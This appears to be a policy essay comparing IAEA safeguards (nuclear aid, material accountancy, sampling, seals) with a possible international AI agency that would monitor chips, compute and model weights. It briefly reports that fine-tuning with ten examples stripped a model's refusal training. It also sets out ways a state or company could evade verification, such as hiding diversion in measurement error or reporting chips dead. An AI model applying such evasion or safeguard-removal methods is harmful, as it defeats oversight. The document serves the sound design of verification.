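*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even apparently innocuous help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the likelihood. He concluded that major suppliers should reconsider assisting other countries' civilian programmes.

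He developed the argument in a book, *Atomic Assistance*. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, the book's cases include American aid to Iran from 1957 to 1979, Soviet aid to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq. These suppliers had aims such as closer alliances and secure oil. An international agency has less reason to use reactors to win allies, so aid from the IAEA may be less dangerous than aid from governments acting alone.

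*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation, the most widely available source of nuclear help, which earlier research had left out. As Miller summarises the finding, states were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons if they received the agency's technical aid on the fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to spent fuel. This is the most uncomfortable result in the literature for anyone who wants to copy the IAEA, because it concerns the agency's own projects. The finding covers only fuel-cycle aid, so it gives no reason to worry about help with crops or hospitals.

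Cause and effect are hard to separate in all such work. A government already considering a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle training, so the aid may partly result from its interest in a bomb. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) published responses to Fuhrmann's article the following year, in *Correspondence*. Matthew Kroenig's own research links proliferation to a much smaller class of help, which he calls "sensitive" assistance: enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. If he is right, suppliers could keep promoting reactors and withhold those items.

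### The case that it does not

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, asked whether countries with nuclear energy programmes have been more likely to seek the bomb. He compared how often countries with and without power reactors began weapons programmes, treating each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 as a separate observation, or "country-year". He counted a weapons programme as begun when a state took important steps toward a weapon, such as a cabinet-level decision.

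| Situation in a given year | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |

If only working reactors count, the energy countries look slightly less likely to start weapons programmes. If reactors under construction count too, they look more than twice as likely to, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time. But the result depends on a few cases, since the energy countries' rate of 0.51 per cent of 780 is only four weapons programmes, and the others' rate of 0.20 per cent of 5,418 is eleven. Iran is hard to classify because it began building a reactor in 1975 but had suspended the work when it started its weapons programme during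 the war with Iraq.

Countries with nuclear energy programmes also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build with or without nuclear power. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models with different measures of energy programmes and different controls for wealth, industry, political system and military threats. Energy programmes were associated with a lower likelihood of seeking weapons in seven of the models, but the effect was not statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level in any of them. When he counted reactors under construction and controlled for wealth and industry, countries with energy programmes had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. In the same model, industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold.

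Miller acknowledges that because these events are so rare, his tests have limited statistical power and could easily miss a modest harmful effect. His comparison of which countries succeeded is even less reliable. Among states that sought nuclear weapons from 1954 on, four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes acquired them (44 per cent), as did three of the eight without (37.5 per cent). Moving North Korea from the second group to the first changes those rates to 50 and 28.5 per cent.

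Miller's results do not directly contradict Fuhrmann's, because Fuhrmann counted agreements, while Miller counted reactors and deliberately left out research programmes. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Sharing know-how might well raise the risk of proliferation while large power programmes limit it.

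One of Miller's two explanations for why nuclear energy programmes might limit proliferation is that they are conspicuous. They buy from foreign firms, occupy large sites and generally come with safeguards, so intelligence agencies and inspectors have much to watch. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted planned exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Buyers or sellers had justified all of these exports as serving civilian power. Iraq made more progress in secret, after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. A 1983 CIA report found no identifiable weapons programme there and judged that a weapon by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor, but Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed.

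Energy programmes also make a country dependent on foreign suppliers. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type. A government that starts a weapons programme risks losing its supply of fuel and spare parts. Suppliers have tightened their terms. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the buyer's facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 1992.

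According to a review of Brown's book *Nuclear Authority* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, sharing technology with North Korea and Iran laid the foundation for today's proliferation worries. Miller's histories of the two countries partly undercut this claim, since North Korea built its reactors secretly and told the IAEA about them only in 1992, seven years after joining the NPT. The histories do not rule out that foreign training helped. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hinder developing countries from building up the capacity to make weapons.

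The evidence against Atoms for Peace is thus weaker than its critics suggest for power reactors, and stronger for fuel-cycle know-how. Miller also credits the restraints to governments that acted because they feared proliferation. This history therefore doesn't show what promotion would have led to without the supply conditions and the intelligence work.

### Would the agency go easy on its clients?

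None of these studies tests whether promotion makes inspectors more lenient. A good test would have to compare how the IAEA treats similar suspicions in countries that receive a lot of its aid and countries that receive little. The closest to direct evidence comes from Patrick Roberts, who writes that conflicting goals within the agency have sometimes slowed its adoption of new safeguards tools. He finds it unclear whether assistance, safeguards or safety should take priority when they conflict. This suggests delay and unclear priorities, but it is far from enough to show that inspectors overlook violations.

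The United States broke up an agency of its own over a similar conflict. The 1954 act that opened nuclear cooperation abroad also let private companies build reactors at home, and it made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. Critics came to think that the commission's enthusiasm for reactors compromised its judgment of them. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The new regulators did not have to promote reactors, so they could more easily speak about the risks. One of them, Victor Gilinsky, soon warned that nuclear energy programmes offered the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky" route to weapons, a remark that Miller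 quotes as typical of the conventional view.

The split shows that a legislature can take the conflict seriously enough to break up an agency. It is a less exact precedent for safeguards. The commission's conflict concerned safety, and an American company that wanted to run a reactor had to accept whichever regulator Congress gave it. The IAEA's members joined by choice, and many wanted the technology more than the inspections. Defenders of the dual mandate say that promotion persuaded them to join. Belfield counts 178 of the 193 UN members as IAEA members, and an agency that offered only inspections might never have attracted so many. That count does not show how many joined for the aid, however, and some would have had to admit inspectors anyway, because the NPT separately obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards.

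Defenders can also point out that the IAEA handles safeguards and technical cooperation in separate departments, each with its own deputy director general, so different officials inspect a reactor and arrange its staff's training. Both departments still answer to one director general and one Board of Governors, an arrangement Congress decided was not good enough in the United States. The agency also continues to promote nuclear energy. In December 2025 it held a symposium on how AI and nuclear energy can benefit each other. Such a meeting seems unlikely to weaken an inspection, but it does remind member states that the inspectors' employer wants the industry to grow.

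The IAEA's record also counts against the suspicion that promoting nuclear technology makes it lenient. Afina and Lewis credit the agency with discovering several cases of non-compliance and helping to reverse most of them. An inspectorate unwilling to offend member states would have found fewer. On present evidence, the dual mandate seems to reduce the IAEA's focus, but outright leniency remains unproven.

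### What could an AI agency offer?

Belfield proposes an AI agency that would share skills, computing infrastructure and projects that use AI for public goods. He writes that it "would not seek to prevent frontier AI development but rather to promote it", while ensuring that developers work safely. Its two roles would conflict more sharply than the IAEA's, because it would promote and police the same activity, the development of frontier models, whereas running a power station and building a bomb are usually different activities. An official who wanted a training run postponed would be arguing against half of the agency's mandate. Belfield could reply that his inspectors would check how developers work, as safety regulators do in many industries, and would not enforce a ban. But the Atomic Energy Commission was also a safety regulator, and it is a closer precedent for such an agency than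 the IAEA is.

The agency could offer expertise, compute or access to models. Miller's explanation of the nuclear record suggests comparing them by whether the supplier can see how the recipient uses the help and can stop it later.

Expertise is the hardest benefit to withdraw, because nobody can take back what a trained engineer knows, and Fuhrmann's finding about the training of scientists illustrates the danger. Compute is easier to withdraw. A government keeps the chips it has imported, but it will want newer ones, which suppliers can withhold, and an agency that offered time on computers it controlled could end the service. Access to a model on the developer's servers can also be cut off, whereas weights cannot be taken back once they are handed over. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that relying on hosted models leaves poorer countries dependent on foreign providers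 and sends their data abroad. That is a fair objection, but the same dependence would let the agency enforce its terms, as dependence on imported fuel does for reactors.

Many governments would want compute from an international agency, even in modest amounts, because most cannot get it at home. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world.

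An AI agency would not own the technology it promoted, because private companies design the chips and train most of the leading models. The nuclear comparison still holds fairly well, since a few American, Chinese, French, Russian and South Korean firms build most of the world's power reactors, and their governments attach conditions through export rules. The United States has done the same with chips. In January 2025 it issued a rule that capped the computing power that could go to many countries and eased the terms for approved buyers, then withdrew it that May. In August it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Governments can therefore set terms for what their companies export, but the August arrangement shows that they may ask for money rather than inspections. A state deciding whether to admit inspectors permanently would also notice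 that the American terms had changed twice in eight months.

Free models weaken the offer further. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and people can run compressed versions of some of them on consumer machines. The cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model of 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Nuclear reactors were not freely available like this in 1968. Because members can get some models for free, an AI agency can bargain only with better ones, or with the means for members to train their own. Gomes observes that cheap access to somebody else's model does not enable a country to train one, so the agency would still have something to trade.

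But some of what an AI agency could trade is itself dangerous. Nuclear suppliers can sell a reactor and refuse to sell an enrichment plant. A general-purpose AI model can't be divided this way, because the same model that helps one chemist design a medicine may help another design a poison. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Gomes reports that in one experiment researchers undid this training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. He calls the equalising potential of open-weight models and their security risks "inseparable". The attack also worked on a model that OpenAI kept on its own servers, because OpenAI let customers adjust it. So an agency that offered remote access would have to control how members adjusted a model as well as what they asked it.

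Gomes concludes that governments should build safeguards around open models instead of withholding them, because people who are refused access will turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. He would start by subsidising chips with built-in controls for national health systems, agricultural advice and schools. Such aid resembles the technical cooperation to which Brown and Kaplow's finding does not apply. It seems the least likely of the possible offers to produce a dangerous capability, but it is probably also the least tempting to a government that wants its own frontier model.

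The bargain would also give the United States and China little reason to admit inspectors. Under the NPT, the states that received help were the ones to be inspected. In AI, these two countries would be giving the help. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent, according to figures that Gomes takes from the research group Epoch AI. Benefit-sharing could still persuade many other countries to sign, which might keep a company from moving its training runs to a country without rules.

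An AI agency does not have to run the aid programme itself. Belfield reports that before France's 2025 AI summit, its organiser, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a scheme to pay for computing in developing countries, and a World AI Organisation to set binding standards. Her proposals separate funding from rule-setting, much as Congress did in 1974. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement already ties chip imports to certification, so his scheme could drop the agency's duty to promote AI and keep its main incentive.

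## How does the IAEA account for nuclear material?

At a declared plant, most safeguards work is a form of auditing. The operator records how much uranium or plutonium has come in, gone out and stayed, and the government reports those figures to the IAEA. Inspectors then measure enough of the material to judge whether the figures are accurate. The IAEA calls this nuclear material accountancy and supports it with seals and cameras. The method works well for material in countable objects such as fuel assemblies. It is much weaker at plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, where ordinary measurement error can exceed the amount needed for many bombs.

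### How much matters, and how soon

The agency plans its inspections around significant quantities and the time a state would need to turn stolen material into metal parts for a bomb. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2022. The detection goals come from *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* by Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (Lyman, 2005).

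| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide and other compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

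These quantities allow for material lost during manufacture, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. They are also partly a convention, since the agency uses 8 kg of plutonium for every country, however skilled its weapon designers are. Critics have disputed the figures.

The conversion times assume that a state has made all its other preparations, such as building the workshops, practising on dummy metal and testing the bomb's non-nuclear parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The match is loose for separated plutonium, because such a state could finish the metal parts in one to three weeks and the detection goal allows a month. The agency may allow itself even longer in countries that have an Additional Protocol and where it has found no sign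 of undeclared nuclear work.

### Keeping the books

Accountancy starts by dividing a plant into "material balance areas". Each area must be drawn so that people can measure everything that crosses its boundary and establish what is inside. A large plant may have several areas. A state can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets.

Within each area, the operator keeps a ledger that lists material by batch and records plutonium in grams. Shipping papers, weighing records and laboratory results support each entry. The operator also keeps operating records, such as how much power a reactor has produced. Inspectors compare these with the ledger, because a reactor's power output indicates how much plutonium should have formed in its fuel.

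The "book inventory", the amount of material that should be present, is the opening stock plus everything received or produced, minus everything shipped or lost. The national authority reports these changes to the agency. Staff in Vienna then match each shipment reported by one area with the receipt reported by another, both within and across borders. If a government invented an export to explain missing material, the reported shipment would have no matching receipt.

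Plant operators periodically stop work and take a physical inventory to establish what nuclear material is actually there. Large plants usually do this once a year, and it takes them about a week to prepare, clean out the equipment, measure the contents and resolve discrepancies. The state then sends the IAEA a list of the results. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the list gives the material's type, quantity, exact location and form (pellets, powder, gas or solution), along with any changes since the previous list.

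The last step is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

Suppose a fuel plant begins the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg. Its book inventory is 350 kg. If the operator finds 348 kg, the material unaccounted for is 2 kg. This figure is negative if the operator finds more than the book inventory.

### What inspectors check for themselves

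Accounts that balance perfectly prove little if the operator supplied every number, so inspectors check the operator's list during the physical inventory or soon after it. They count items, read identification numbers and weigh containers. They also measure radiation from outside the containers, since plutonium emits neutrons and gamma rays that instruments can detect through the wall of a can. For greater precision, they take small samples, which chemists analyse at the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria, usually destroying them.

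Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they choose items at random. The IAEA's basic formula for the number to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items, D is the smallest number that a thief would have to empty to obtain the target amount, and β is the chance the agency will accept of missing all of them. Take a store with 200 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. Anyone who wants 8 kg must empty at least four. For a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors need to check 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4)), or 106 cans.

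A cleverer thief would take 40 grams from every can, which also comes to 8 kg. Every can would then be short by only 2 per cent, which a quick radiation reading might not show. So the agency tests some of the sampled cans with fast, rough measurements to find empty ones, and others with slow, precise measurements to find any that are slightly depleted.

Both of these thieves leave the records unchanged and claim that the missing material is still there. The operator's own balance comes out at zero, and only an independent measurement can expose the theft. The other main method is to take the material and let the loss appear as material unaccounted for, in the hope that everyone will attribute it to measurement error. A government can help conceal the loss by exaggerating how much plutonium went out with the waste. It can also borrow material from another plant during an inspection, or replace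 real fuel assemblies with dummies.

### Counting objects and measuring powders

Most reactors and fuel stores are "item" facilities, where the material stays in individually identifiable objects. The material unaccounted for at these facilities should be exactly zero. Any other figure means that somebody made a mistake or took something, and inspectors can look for the missing object.

Enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants handle material in bulk, as gas, powder, pellets or solution. Their material balance almost never comes to zero, because every weighing and analysis has some error. The IAEA's published reference values for the expected uncertainty in a whole balance are 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant, 0.5 per cent at a plant making plutonium fuel, 1 per cent for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, 4 per cent at a scrap store and 25 per cent at a waste store.

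Some of the material, called "hold-up", also stays in the plant. Powder settles in corners and filters, and plutonium plates onto the inside of pipes. Operators estimate much of the hold-up with models, which are less accurate than ordinary measurements, and some of it will come out only when they dismantle the plant.

### A plant that handles eight tonnes a year

Reprocessing plants are the hardest to account for, because they dissolve spent fuel and separate large amounts of plutonium in liquid form. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has the expected uncertainty of 1 per cent, one standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results scatter, is 80 kg. Even if nobody steals anything, the measured and recorded amounts will differ by more than 80 kg in about one year in three.

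The agency has to decide what shortfall should raise an alarm. If it accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years when nothing is missing, it sets the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. But a real loss of 132 kg would trigger this alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For the alarm to sound 95 per cent of the time, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

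3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. A government that took one, 8 kg, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. To detect 8 kg with the same confidence, the plant would have to close its annual balance to within about 0.03 per cent, 33 times better than the reference value.

Setting a test to give fewer false alarms means that larger losses can go undetected. Such tests normally use a low false alarm rate, and the IAEA gives 1 per cent as an example. At that rate, the detectable loss rises to about 318 kg, or 40 significant quantities.

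More frequent balances help because less plutonium passes through the plant between inventories. The table applies the same 1 per cent uncertainty to shorter periods.

| Time between inventories | Plutonium handled | One standard deviation | Loss detected with 95% probability | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 2.7 |
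| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg | 0.6 |

Weekly balances would not solve the problem, because the simple calculation leaves out the error in measuring the inventories. If the plant's tanks and pipes hold 500 kg of plutonium, and the operator can measure it to 1 per cent, the opening and closing inventories each add an independent error of 5 kg, however short the time between them. The combined standard deviation is then about 7 kg and the detectable loss about 24 kg, or three significant quantities.

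A thief can also evade frequent balances by stealing slowly. Taking 8 kg in a year requires only about 150 grams a week, far too little to trigger a weekly alarm. Analysts can add the balances together to look for a trend, but how well this works depends on the type of error. If each month's error is independent of the others, high and low readings partly cancel, and the smallest loss they could detect over a year falls to about 76 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument makes every month's balance wrong in the same direction, and the figure goes back to 263 kg.

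The more often a plant calculates a balance, the more likely it is to have a false alarm. If the chance is 5 per cent at each balance, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent with monthly balances and 93 per cent with weekly ones.

Lyman thinks the agency should accept more false alarms in return for better detection. He argues that people have accepted them at airports since the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a reasonable tradeoff for security. A false alarm at a plutonium plant is more serious, because it may stop production and cast suspicion on a government rather than delay a traveller by a few minutes. But an undetected loss of plutonium could also do far more harm than a threat missed at an airport.

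### Marvin Miller's objection and the agency's response

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described this problem in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute in Washington, using the reprocessing plant that Japan planned at Rokkasho, which would handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. He calculated that with an annual inventory and 1 per cent uncertainty, the smallest loss the agency could detect with confidence was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. This is slightly lower than the 263 kg above because his figure implies that about 7,500 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant each year.

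Marvin Miller concluded that technical and political obstacles kept the IAEA from meeting its detection goals at large plutonium plants. He thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by those goals, partly to keep the system credible and partly because a strict international standard would push countries to guard against theft by their own staff. The agency treats the goals more as planning aids for deciding how often to inspect and how much to measure, and it claims to offer "credible assurances", not certainty.

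According to Lyman, the IAEA had already acknowledged that it could not meet the goal of one significant quantity in practice, and had adopted a second, looser goal based on what measurement at each plant could detect. The 263 kg figure comes from the formula for that looser goal. The agency then stopped using it, and neither the revised inspection criteria of 1991 nor the 2001 edition of the glossary mentions it. Some people took this as a sign of stricter standards, but Lyman suspects that the agency may have wanted to hide how poorly accountancy performed.

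Dropping the looser goal did not improve the instruments. The IAEA still defines its inspection goal as being able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more, and in 2022 it still listed an uncertainty of 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing. Lyman treated the same figure in the 2001 edition as the best evidence that measurement had hardly improved since 1990. The evidence is weaker than he supposed because the agency set these reference values in the 1970s from experience at working plants and has kept them as a fixed benchmark. It updates a separate list of targets for individual measurements as techniques improve. Some plants may therefore do better than 1 per cent, but they would need to do much better to bring an annual balance down to 8 kg.

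The main technical answer has been "near real time accountancy". Operators keep a running account of the material in each piece of equipment and estimate what they cannot measure, so they can close balances often without stopping the plant. Marvin Miller calculated that weekly balances could reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity. A physical inventory requires a shutdown and takes a week, so a plant cannot do one every week. The method's success therefore depends on how accurately operators can measure plutonium as it moves through the pipes.

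### What happened at real plants

A large discrepancy can last for years without anyone proving a theft, as happened at Tokai in Japan. A plant making plutonium fuel opened there in 1988, and its operators soon noticed powder collecting in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. With American specialists from Los Alamos, they built an instrument to measure the powder in place, but its uncertainty was about 15 per cent. By 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was powder in the gloveboxes, the measurement could be off by more than 10 kg, so the instrument alone could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

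The agency asked the operator to cut open the gloveboxes and recover the powder, but the operator resisted. Japanese officials maintained that they knew where the plutonium was and that inspectors had verified the residue that April, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear information service. They also admitted having known about the problem since 1988. The dispute progressed only after the Nuclear Control Institute made it public. The operator then spent $100 million to clean out and replace equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the discrepancy was below 10 kg. That is consistent with the innocent explanation that the plutonium had stayed in the equipment, but the announcement came eight years after the plant opened, and the detection goal was one month.

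The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a different problem, because nobody can directly weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel assembly. The reactor's operator estimates the amount, and the reprocessing plant measures it after dissolving the fuel. Between 1977 and January 2003, the measurements fell short of the estimates by a total of 206 kg, or nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium the plant had handled. Japan later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal cladding left over from the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the amounts in the waste and cladding so precisely.

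The Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain provides evidence for both sides. A pipe feeding one of the tanks where staff measured incoming fuel broke, and solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or some 24 significant quantities, leaked inside the plant. Staff noticed the problem about eight months later, in March 2005, through the material accounts rather than the safety instruments, several of which were not working. Accountancy therefore detected a loss that other systems had missed, but only after months, although the plant's owner had described its near real time accountancy as fully operational. European inspectors, who had access to the plant's data and their own goal of detecting losses within a month, do not appear to have noticed it any sooner.

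Lyman chose these cases, all from 2005 or earlier, to show failure, and none involved a known theft. They still show that the agency has few quick ways to resolve an alarm at a bulk plant and may need the operator to stop work and spend a lot of money.

### Seals, cameras and design checks

Repeating every measurement at every visit would take far too long, so once inspectors have measured what is in a container, they try to make sure that nobody changes the contents before they return. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge".

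A seal joins the moving parts of a container so that nobody can open it without breaking either the seal or the container. The simplest kind is a loop of wire with a numbered, uniquely marked closure. More elaborate seals run light through a fibre-optic loop and record every opening, and inspectors can read some of them remotely. At a power reactor, a seal can cover the closed core for the 18 months or so between refuellings. The agency still makes its annual check during that time, but it relies on the seal for the fuel in the core, which nobody can see.

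Cameras and automatic sensors monitor places where material has to move. Gamma detectors count spent fuel bundles as they leave reactors that refuel while running. Other detectors monitor doorways for radiation. At some research reactors, instruments calculate the reactor's power from the temperature and flow of its cooling water. This can reveal whether the operator has secretly irradiated extra uranium to make plutonium. The equipment authenticates its data so the agency can tell whether someone has altered it.

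A broken seal or a gap in a recording does not prove theft, since workers break seals by accident. Inspectors have to measure the material again. If they cannot measure it well, as with contaminated scrap, the cameras cannot settle whether any was stolen, though they can make theft harder. If a government tried to hide 100 kg of plutonium in the measurement error of the plant above, the annual balance would have about a one-in-three chance of triggering an alarm, and the government would also have to get the plutonium past the detectors. Combining the balance with these other measures is probably the best reply to Marvin Miller, whose calculation covers only the balance.

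The agency uses design information to place this equipment, and a state must start sending that information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Inspectors then compare the building with the plans, because a pipe missing from the drawings could carry plutonium past every instrument. They also list the plant's essential equipment, which helps them judge what the plant can make. At an enrichment plant this can matter more than the material balance, since an operator might rearrange the machines to produce highly enriched uranium.

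The system depends heavily on the host country's goodwill. Lyman quotes members of the team that designed the safeguards for Rokkasho, who called "open and full cooperation" between the agency, the state and the operator the most important factor in their success. The agency shares a laboratory there with the operator. Lyman points out that a hostile government, which is the case that matters most, would not cooperate in this way. Accountancy also cannot find undeclared plants, and Baker notes that the older safeguards system repeatedly missed them.

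### Why the method works at all

Accountancy is weak at bulk plants, but it still gives the agency a definite question to ask at every declared site. Five properties of plutonium and highly enriched uranium make this possible.

- **A bomb needs one of them.** Inspectors who can account for all of a state's fissile material do not have to follow its weapon designers, explosives and missiles as well.
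- **They are hard to make.** Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Producing either material in quantity takes reactors and reprocessing plants, or enrichment plants, so the material starts out in a small number of places.
- **They are conserved.** Plutonium that leaves one container must be in another, or in the pipes or the waste. Reactors consume some of it and some decays, but physicists can calculate both losses. Nobody can copy it, so a thief leaves a shortage behind.
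- **Instruments can detect them.** Both materials emit radiation, and chemists can identify the isotopes in a small sample. An inspector can therefore test what is in a can without trusting the label.
- **The amount needed for a bomb hardly changes.** The agency used 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 when Marvin Miller wrote in 1990, and it used the same figures in 2022. Better computers and more experienced engineers have not forced it to redraw the threshold every few years.

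## Can chips, computation or models be counted as plutonium is?

Inspectors could count AI chips, in one respect more easily than they count plutonium. They could not count models, algorithms or data this way, because someone can copy these and leave the originals in place. Computation falls in between, because inspectors can estimate it from records but cannot measure it afterwards. Even an accurate chip count would be harder to interpret than a plutonium count, because the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, while the IAEA's threshold for plutonium stays at 8 kg.

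### What exactly the critics object to

According to Digital Watch's summary, Stewart objects that AI is intangible. Afina and Lewis agree, and conclude that methods like the IAEA's "would therefore not work for AI". But they also concede that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers with enormous processing power. A supercomputer is as tangible as a reactor, so their argument is much stronger against attempts to contain finished models than against attempts to monitor companies making them.

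In their essay for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn base their argument on "excludability", or how far anyone can restrict access to a resource. A physical object can fail this test if enough people can make or buy it. Horowitz and Kahn also doubt that chips will always matter so much, because better algorithms and model designs can raise performance without more hardware.

Panda's objection that nobody can define a significant quantity of compute would stand even if every chip had a serial number and never moved. In the Russian text of their Foreign Affairs essay, carried by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, he and LaRoche write that people can track and count nuclear materials far better than the components of AI. Digi24's Romanian summary of the essay, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, contrasts bomb materials with models that people can copy, transfer and adapt.

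A defender of an "IAEA for AI" can answer Stewart by pointing to a data centre. That reply does not answer Panda, and it answers Horowitz and Kahn only while few firms can fill a data centre with good chips.

### Weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could send it anywhere in a little over two hours.

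Suppose a company declares one such model in January and an employee copies it in June. At the end of the year, the inspector finds one model, which matches the records, so nothing appears to be missing. Copying a file, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves no shortage, so more careful measurement would not reveal the copy.

Inspectors could still confirm that the model on a company's servers is the one it declared by comparing hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from a file. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But inspectors can't tell from a hash whether copies exist elsewhere, and changing a single weight produces a different hash. If someone adjusts or compresses a stolen model, its hash will no longer match the register, even though the model can do nearly the same things.

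The remaining part of safeguards is containment, which uses seals and cameras. A developer can keep model weights on a few guarded machines and limit how fast data may leave them. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to remove one terabyte. Anthropic described such limits among the security measures it adopted in May 2025. They help against spies and disloyal staff, but the IAEA's main suspect is the host government, often with the plant operator's help. A developer that wants a second copy of its own model can lift the limit.

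Even this becomes impossible once a model is published. Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that once a developer releases a model openly, "very little can be done to prevent its widespread use", and that many models one generation behind the best are already free to download. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, in War on the Rocks, quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing such a capability to the public. Under the nearest provision in the IAEA's model agreement, the agency stops safeguarding material once it has been used up, or is so diluted or scattered that nobody could recover it for nuclear use. A published AI model cannot be recovered either, but anyone can still use it.

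An agency could control open weights only by acting after training and before publication. That would be licensing, which has almost no precedent in nuclear safeguards.

### Algorithms and data

An algorithm here is a method of designing or training a model, so inspectors cannot weigh it as they can plutonium. Researchers publish many algorithms, and staff who change jobs carry others in their heads.

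This alone does not separate AI from nuclear weapons. Panda notes that the Manhattan Project's scientists already understood that the bomb had no essential "secret" whose protection could stop its spread. Governments concentrated instead on materials, which even the best design needs. A skilled designer needs somewhat less plutonium than a beginner, but in AI a better algorithm can cut the required computation by more than half in a year. Advances that inspectors cannot see therefore keep changing what can be done with the computation they can measure.

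Training data is no easier to count. Much of the text comes from the public internet, and anyone can copy the rest as easily as model weights. Developers also use models to generate new training data. A treaty might restrict a few especially dangerous datasets, such as detailed results on making pathogens more infectious, but that would be a rule about secrecy and access rather than a way to count data. The quality of the data also matters, and there is no unit for measuring it.

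### Chips

Chips are much more like nuclear material. They are expensive physical objects that nobody can copy like a file, and a chip that leaves one building must be somewhere else. They are also separate objects that can be counted, so a data centre would be an "item" facility, like a store of fuel assemblies.

A site with 160,000 chips, eight to a server, would have 20,000 servers. If the owner secretly removed 1,000 of them and left empty cases in the racks, an inspector picking servers at random would need to open only 60 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an empty case, according to the IAEA's sampling formula. If the owner had removed only 100, the inspector would need to open about 590. A small team could do that, though it would be tedious. Extra work by inspectors would not make missing material similarly detectable in a reprocessing plant's annual balance. An inspector could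 also give a server a test calculation, since a fake would not return the right answer at the right speed.

A company that wanted to cheat would probably falsify its records. Chips fail, so it could report working ones as dead. If it reported 5 per cent of this site's chips dead each year, it would write off 8,000 of them. Inspectors would have to see the dead chips, preferably crushed.

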